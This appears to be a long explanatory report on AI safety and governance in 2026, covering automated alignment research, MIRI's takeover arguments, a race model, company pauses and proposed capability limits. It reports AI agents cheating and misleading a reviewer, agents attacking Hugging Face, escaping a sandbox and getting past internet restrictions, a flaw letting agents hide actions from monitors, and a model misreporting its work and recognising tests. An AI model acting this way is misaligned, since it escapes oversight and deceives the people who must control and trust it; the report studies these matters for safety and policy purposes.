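Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to the problem of superintelligence, in which a weaker model helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on Epoch's index. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result is promising, but two points is a small step, since GPT-4 and Astra are about 41 points apart on the same index. The audit also covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

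Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported. A more capable agent that tried harder to avoid detection might cheat more successfully.

Slow feedback may be the main obstacle to faster safety research. The agents could try 150 ideas because each took half an hour to train. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for three days, 150 trials would take 90 days even with five running at once. Rare failures are even harder to work on, and agents can't work against a failure that has no test. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also cite Bowkis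 and colleagues, who argue that automated research can be dangerous when human judgement is the only check on it, because people may miss the errors. Since the same kinds of agent can do capability research, automation could speed up safety work and still leave it further behind capability.

### Whether lessons carry over

All this evidence comes from systems that people can still switch off. If capability rises gradually, developers can hope to learn from each model how to handle the next. This has happened to some extent. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI isolated its training more strictly, monitored all of Astra's tool use, and required an alignment evaluation before internal use. AISI based its hacking exercises on attacks that models had carried out against real software projects.

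The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects this process to fail when it matters most. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that many of the problems with superintelligence don't appear in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them on "the first critical try". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the case at greater length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

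MIRI argues that a weak system with bad goals has good reason to cooperate, because people would stop it if it rebelled. A system that could overpower people would not have that reason. MIRI compares safety testing to trying to find out whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. If the first system with a real opportunity to overpower people takes it, there may be nobody left to apply the lesson.

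Even if capability rises continuously, one small improvement could make a takeover feasible, just as a small gain in per-step accuracy can turn a 50-step task from a likely failure into a likely success.

AI systems may reveal bad goals before they are strong enough to overcome human control. Some would misjudge their chances and try too early, while people could still stop them and study what went wrong. MIRI accepts that the first systems to deceive their evaluators do it badly, but fears that observers will dismiss the behaviour as harmless or that training will teach later systems to hide it. The dispute is therefore partly about how developers will respond to early warnings.

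Whether safety research can keep pace also depends on what training does to a system. If training gives a weak system a real disposition to respect people's limits, that disposition might survive as the system improves. MIRI thinks training mostly changes outward behaviour. It compares training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar and fat that was a good guide to food until they invented junk food. On this view, good behaviour in today's models could disappear in new circumstances without any deliberate deception. MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively. That estimate relies on this pessimism about training, because the argument that tests on weaker systems can't prove a stronger one safe doesn't show that the stronger one is likely to be dangerous.

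A passed test is weaker evidence that a model is trustworthy if a deceptive model would be likely to pass it too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, meaning it behaves well only when it thinks people are watching, and that a trustworthy model passes a test 99% of the time. If a deceptive model would pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is deceptive from 20% to 11%. If a deceptive model recognises tests and also passes 99% of the time, the chance stays at 20% however many tests the model passes. Astra's awareness of tests therefore matters even though its results were good.

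The Hugging Face attack was a small version of the jump that MIRI describes. OpenAI had developed its safeguards on weaker models, and they failed when its agents became able to break into another company. That supports MIRI's view that lessons from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones. But the failure was survivable and OpenAI changed its methods, as people who favour gradual progress would expect at this stage.

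The gradual view would have better evidence behind it if developers predicted how each new model would fail before training it, and were right for several generations. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on past models to make such predictions. It would also help if auditors kept finding flaws that their colleagues had secretly planted, even as the models grew stronger. The most relevant test would be whether models still behaved well when they had convincing reasons to believe that nobody was watching and that misconduct would succeed.

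MIRI's view would gain support if fixes repeatedly stopped working when models acquired new abilities, or if good behaviour depended on models recognising tests. The evidence from Astra is mixed. Its reasoning is harder to monitor and it mentions tests more often, but it committed fewer serious violations in the tasks where neither it nor Sol mentioned a test.

No experiment on a system that people can still overpower will settle the matter completely. Correct predictions over several generations of systems would make the next step safer to try, though they would not prove it safe, and repeated failures would be a strong reason to stop.

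## Why developers race even when they would rather slow down

A developer with evidence that its systems are unsafe may believe it should stop and still continue. If it stops and its rivals don't, it loses its position, and somebody else may build the dangerous system anyway. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said the industry should slow down, but their companies kept competing to build stronger models.

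### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turn this problem into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions affect the outcome.

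A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, teams' capabilities can differ by up to ten points, and a team that drops every precaution gains one. If µ is 0.1, a team with no precautions always beats a completely safe one.

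Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium for n teams is

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss are equal at the value of s in the formula.

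Take two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. Now suppose one team cuts its safety to 0.9. It loses only if its rival is more than 0.1 more capable, so it wins 59.5% of the time and expects 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same temptation. They reach equilibrium when both have a safety level of 0.5:

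| One team's safety, while its rival stays at 0.5 | Its chance of winning | Its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.238 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 40.5% | 0.243 |

Neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. Yet each expects half of what it would get if both were completely safe, and the chance of disaster is 50% instead of zero. Both teams would gain from an agreement to be safe, but each would then be tempted to break it.

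### Rivals, enmity and information

The risk also depends on the number of teams, how much they mind losing, and what they know. With µ still at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
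| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make every case in the table more dangerous, and lower enmity makes every case safer. The effect of information is more surprising. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning safely, so it gambles. When all the capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. A race between two strong teams that are almost level is therefore very dangerous.

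Adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks with safety in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real research groups were close to the case with no information, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now know much more about where they stand, thanks to benchmarks and frequent releases. Publishing models' capabilities for safety reasons therefore has a drawback, since rivals read the same reports. But Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. They suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, and that researchers favour technical approaches in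 which recklessness brings little advantage.

The model assumes one race with one winner, and precautions that only slow a team down. In practice, people dispute both assumptions.

### Whether anyone can win

Suleyman writes that Microsoft rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" and sees the work as part of a wider human endeavour. A company can reject the narrative and still have competitors, so this does little to rebut the model. A better reason to doubt that anyone can win is that AI spreads quickly. If the loser has much the same system a few months later, losing does it little harm. In the model, that means low enmity and safer choices.

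But a few months could matter a great deal if the leader's AI speeds up its research. The model also omits a danger created by the spread of AI, which is that the teams that come second build their systems too, and a careful winner can't protect people from those systems.

Companies can also profit from a temporary lead, which helps them attract customers, staff and the large investments they need. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Elon Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development, while both companies' chief executives were backing a slower pace.

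### When safety helps a company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also improve safety. His November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and market pressure leads others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

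The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then get a false impression of what recruits want. The evidence for the mechanism is also Amodei's own account of how his company influences its rivals.

Some safety failures also make a product worse. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. Customers don't want that, so OpenAI would have had a reason to fix it even if it weren't worried about catastrophe.

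Other precautions do make a company's model less useful. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks. Persistence makes a model more useful, but it may also make it more likely to work around a restriction. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its assigned scope and avoiding laziness when it meets an obstacle. Competition will probably encourage companies to fix dishonest reporting, but it gives them much less reason to accept a model that gives up sooner.

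### The United States and China

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In the model, this view amounts to very high enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1, meaning a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, but they don't analyse that case.

Amodei proposes slowing down without letting China overtake. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. In the model's terms, these measures would lengthen the American lead so that American companies could use more of it for safety.

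The measures could also make the rivalry worse. If they raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety would stay at one-third. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. He also reports that President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins".

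Amodei estimates that American companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in most cases, but he hopes that slowing down could provide an extra year or two for alignment research. If American companies alone slowed down by that much and China kept its pace, they would lose their whole lead. Amodei's plan therefore needs China to slow down as well, either by agreement or because it can no longer get the chips and model outputs it relies on. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and the United States has other ways to restrain China. If he is right, American companies have more room to be careful than they are using.

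### Whether a careful developer should stay in front

Someone who thinks their own company is the most careful has a reason to keep going. The commenter RogerDearnaley makes this argument with rough numbers under a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if the careful company builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. On those numbers, the company shouldn't stop alone, because the rival would build it instead.

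If the careful company has an even chance of finishing first, staying in the race makes the overall chance of a good outcome 70%, compared with 60% if it leaves. But its presence may make both companies hurry. If hurrying lowers each company's chance of success by ten points, the overall chance falls to 60%, and staying has no benefit. If hurrying lowers them by more, a good outcome is less likely than if the careful company had left.

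Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can push others harder towards better practices but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi replies that Anthropic only sometimes makes such sacrifices, and that its example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies a faster race. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence others from second place.

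The argument is more dangerous when several companies accept it. If each believes that only it can build AI safely, it will see a rival's success as close to a disaster, and in the model such high enmity makes everyone take more risks. The comparison between staying and leaving also omits the option of all the companies slowing down together, which could be better than either.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

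In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It dropped its promise to hold models back if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The games website Attack of the Fanboy reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saw no sense in making such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic said it would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and would delay development if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

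This closely resembles the model's result for public capabilities. A company can take extra time for safety only if it has a lead. Transformer's headline, *The end of voluntary pauses*, nevertheless proved premature, at least for short pauses.

Anthropic raised the idea of a general slowdown in its June report on AI that builds AI. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that a few days earlier, the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public. In July, employees supported the idea of a slowdown in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

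In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to confine it. Heath (2026) reported the pause on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that part of the pause lasted two weeks and that the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

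*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which links to the July letter, called on 12 September for companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

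Anthropic unilaterally promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. But Amodei left limits on the rate of progress for companies and governments to set together, partly because the law makes some agreements between companies difficult. He argued that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. A developer can therefore sincerely want a slower race while still competing in it.

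Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would adopt the same kind of evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little to slow a race in which companies use their own models to build the next ones.

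Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) lists Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with Trump and Jensen Huang among those who rejected a slowdown. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. A company can reasonably prefer to decide on delays case by case, but then each company judges for itself how cautious it can be.

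OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions. The company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found unknown software flaws and routes to the internet, which the company then closed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

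The pause therefore did some good, but outsiders couldn't confirm that it had lasted long enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

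### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. That makes this delay better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed failures that the company urgently needed to fix.

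Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. Against Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind, the same delay would use up about 12% to 23% of the lead. METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now bring about as much progress as twelve did then.

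But Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. If so, the delay set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but it doesn't replace an independent check.

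Anthropic's other steps make it less likely that the delay was only a scheduling change. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. It had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another while testing continued.

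Anthropic also planned to try a 14-day wait before it used a new model to help build more powerful successors. This deals directly with the feedback that Musk's approach would leave alone, and it could delay research only a little. Anthropic could keep using the old model during the wait, so if the new one would make research 20% faster, the wait would set progress back by about 2.8 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would set it back by 12 to 18 days.

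However, two weeks may not be enough to find a serious problem. OpenAI needed a week just to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a subtle flaw in a model's goals would be much harder to spot.

### What a company can do alone

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, so investors evidently didn't see the announcement as entirely bad news. The rise is weak evidence that safety is profitable, because one day's trading reflects many things and Anthropic hadn't yet lost a customer to a faster rival. OpenAI had also slowed down that autumn, so Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest competitor.

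The companies have been quickest to copy a measure that doesn't require them to fall behind. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators almost immediately, which supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top. But thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Limited access makes a pause harder to verify, and a rival that can't verify a pause has less reason to join it.

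These pauses fit the race model fairly well, since each was short compared with the lead a frontier company might have. They also show that some voluntary delay is possible despite competition. We can't tell from them whether a company would stop for a year while a rival kept training, or whether its investors and staff would stay if the rival overtook it. No group of companies has yet tried stopping together under rules that each could check the others were following.

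## Thresholds, ceilings and bans on superintelligence

By December 2026, AI companies and lawmakers had proposed several rules that would make progress depend on safety. Some set a capability threshold that developers may pass only after showing that stated safeguards work. OpenAI has also proposed a capability ceiling, which would limit how far AI may surpass people even if it is safe in other respects. Other people want to ban superintelligence outright.

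Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^25 computing operations to train a model that is better at mathematics than any person but no better than the median adult at most other work. Whether the company could train, release or build on this model would depend heavily on which of these rules applied.

### Company frameworks and safety cases

The largest developers already set thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In each area, OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a High or Critical level. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

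The mathematics model wouldn't reach either level just by proving theorems. But much of the encryption that protects banks relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. If the model found a fast way to factor them, it would be a serious threat, and OpenAI would discover this only if a tester thought to check.

A company can also change its own rules. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic has already dropped its promise to hold models back. Companies are therefore most likely to weaken these frameworks when competition is most intense.

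In his OpenAI essay of 22 November 2026, Pachocki asks developers to agree on how to evaluate new models and to "red-team safety cases" for them by the time anyone first uses them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Red-teaming it means looking for flaws in the argument.

For example, a developer might argue that its model can't sabotage the company's research because the model has to write out any complicated plan, a monitor reads everything it writes, and staff stop whatever the monitor reports. All three claims have to be true. If each is 90% likely to be true and they are independent, the argument has only a 73% chance of holding. A good red team would probably start with the first claim, since Astra can already do more than earlier models without visible reasoning.

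Requiring a convincing safety case also means that a company has to wait when the evidence is poor, whereas in ordinary testing it goes ahead unless testers find a problem. This matters a lot for models that may recognise tests, because a clean result from such a model may not be enough to make the case.

### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

Pachocki also wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. After that they would set the next limit. He doesn't give a number for the first limit. If developers chose a log-perplexity of 0.70, a company could track the figure during pretraining and stop the run when it fell to that level.

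He thinks the industry has little time to agree. AI systems could suddenly produce many improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, much as they began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects AI to speed up alignment and monitoring research too, but probably not enough to let pretraining advance as fast as it could.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's pretraining loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is less satisfied with it as the basis for a limit, and thinks a complete system would have to make up for its drawbacks. Like Pachocki, he notes that loss doesn't capture gains made after pretraining, including those from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and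 gets a score.

That leaves a large gap, because a company could stop pretraining at 0.70 and then spend a year making the model more capable through reinforcement learning. The mathematics model might be a fairly ordinary predictor that was then trained on millions of problems with an automatic proof checker. If so, its perplexity would not indicate what it could do.

The milestone could be as hard to agree on as the number. Suppose a new monitor catches 95% of the sabotage that testers plant in one company's models but only 60% in another's. The first company would want to continue, and the second would have a strong incentive to argue that 60% was enough. Pachocki wants an industry standard to specify what developers must achieve, but the developers who write it will themselves be waiting to continue.

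### Anthropic's legislative proposals

Anthropic wants the law to take some of these decisions away from companies. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, is a set of proposals for the US government. The main one would give government the power to block dangerous AI deployments (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). According to Digital Applied's *Anthropic’s AI Policy Blueprint* (2026), testing would be mandatory for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which would include the mathematics model.

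In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

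It would be hard to prove that an unreleased model poses an imminent danger. If testers thought there was a 5% chance that the mathematics model could break bank encryption within a year, the expected damage might be many billions of dollars, but a judge could reasonably doubt that the harm was imminent. The draft also let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the results. An evaluator might still go easy on a company that it hoped would hire it again.

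Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise it, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports. On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out:

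1. Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's, in an arrangement like bank supervision.
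4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to advance its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds, and regulators can block models that pass them without matching improvements in safety.

These powers are much broader than those in the October draft. An "unacceptable" risk doesn't have to be imminent, and regulators could intervene before a company had finished training a model. The fifth principle also puts more of the burden of proof on the developer. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but he doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

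Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The rule would need a careful definition of "much more capable". If it meant five points on Epoch's index, a company could build a series of models four points apart and never have to wait. Regulators could close that loophole by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

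The exception for safety work is harder to enforce. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that in Anthropic's 14-day trial, the company itself decides what counts as safety work and what as capability research. Some work is plainly both. An agent that finds bugs in training software makes the next model safer and helps the company finish it sooner.

thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that they would have teeth, because any developer could game them. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy that it treats as the real one. He has the same worry about testing, which the major laboratories already do. A failed test helps only if it obliges someone to stop.

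### OpenAI's ceiling

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence. They endorse thresholds and think the criteria for passing the first one should focus on monitorability. They also want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which would apply even if alignment succeeded.

Their reason is that people could lose control of a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. For example, a government might ask a trustworthy superintelligence how to run the economy. If the advice always worked, officials might keep following it until, after 20 years, nobody in the finance ministry could check it or manage without it. The system wouldn't have deceived or attacked anyone, but people would no longer be governing themselves in any real sense. A safety case showing that the system was aligned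 wouldn't address this problem.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They asked other developers to make the same commitment. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that the proposed limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human capabilities grew. He called the proposal a high-level idea and said the details would matter a lot.

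Altman and Brockman don't give a number for the ceiling, say who would enforce it or set a date for it to begin. They also don't explain what would happen to a developer that exceeded it, or who could agree to raise it.

They also need a way to compare AI with people, and perplexity is a poor one. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next token. By this measure, AI passed people years ago, when it was still much worse at most work. A ceiling relative to people would need something more like Google DeepMind's profile of ten faculties, which isn't ready to use.

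Even with such a profile, the mathematics model would be a difficult case. It would be well below a ceiling on average ability. A ceiling on each separate ability might make it illegal, but might also make a chess program illegal.

The ceiling also depends on whether "human capabilities" include what people can do with AI tools. A mathematician with an AI assistant can do more than one without. If assisted work counts, every better tool would raise the ceiling, and it could keep rising without anyone deciding that it should. If only unaided abilities count, the ceiling would barely move in a lifetime.

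The Canadian writer Stephen Downes, commenting on the OpenAI post, called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh a criticism of the idea, because a revisable limit still restrains a developer who has to persuade someone else to revise it. But it is a fair criticism of the current proposal, since nothing in it would prevent OpenAI from raising its own ceiling. The US debt ceiling is a discouraging precedent. Congress has raised or suspended it dozens of times, usually because the government was about to hit it.

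### Bans

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. The statement is about AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so the prohibition would not cover the mathematics model.

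Because people could lift the prohibition, it works like a very high threshold. The decision to proceed would move from developers to scientists and the public. But the signatories didn't define consensus or explain how to measure it. It's unclear, for example, whether there would be a consensus if 80% of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe and most of the rest expected it to kill everyone.

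Legislators have since turned the idea into bills. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has put one forward, though few bills from individual MPs become law without the government's support. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced another (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* says it would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. After Amodei published his principles, Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

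The Sanders-Casar bill would also pause AI above 10^25 operations. Under a ban on superintelligence, prosecutors might be unable to prove that a system was superintelligent until somebody had built it. The pause addresses this problem because a limit on computation can apply before training starts, and inspectors can count chips and hours without judging how intelligent the result will be.

However, the line is very low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, which came out in 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 operations. The pause would therefore cover many models that nobody considers close to superintelligence. The mathematics model would be well outside the ban but three times over the line for the pause.

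"Permanently" is also less absolute than it sounds, because a later Congress could repeal the law. In practice, a threshold lets development continue once the developer satisfies a regulator, while a ban would require supporters of superintelligence to first win a vote in both houses of Congress.

That vote is a long way off, because the ban hasn't passed. Casar was still campaigning for the bill on 30 November. If it hasn't passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will expire, and he and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

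### What would happen to the mathematics model

| Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own framework | release, unless testers find a dangerous use |
| Pachocki's limit | no effect if its perplexity is above the limit, however good its mathematics |
| Anthropic's October draft | release, unless it poses an imminent danger on a large scale |
| Amodei's five principles | a block if it passes a threshold without matching safeguards, but there are no thresholds yet |
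| OpenAI's ceiling | unclear |
| October 2025 statement | legal, because it isn't superhuman at nearly everything |
| Sanders-Casar bill | outside the ban but subject to the pause |

The pause is the only rule that would clearly stop the mathematics model, and it would apply regardless of the model's abilities. It would apply equally to a model of the same size that only translated menus. But if the mathematics model could break encryption, the pause might prevent a disaster that most of the other rules would not.

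A regulator could combine the two approaches by using computation to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which ones to block. Anthropic's June framework uses the same figure of 10^25 operations in this way. Testers would then examine the mathematics model closely, and its developer could release it if the results were good. This seems better than relying on either measure alone, though it still depends on testers thinking of the right questions.

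### Arbitrary lines and moving ones

Any threshold on a continuous scale is somewhat arbitrary. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 operations is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^25, but the pause would cover only the first. Developers would probably train many models just below the threshold.

The developer of the mathematics model could get under the threshold by cutting its computation to a third. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, this would lower the model's score on Epoch's index by about 7 points, or roughly six months of progress at the recent rate. Having many models just under the threshold matters much less if the threshold is well below the dangerous level.

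Better algorithms make the problem worse each year. At the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer could build an equally capable mathematics model with 10^25 operations after one year. After three years, a model trained with about 4 × 10^23 operations, close to what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, would match one that needs 10^25 today. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to hold capability at the same level, until the law applied to university laboratories. The computation needed might fall more slowly in practice, because better algorithms seem to have helped small models less.

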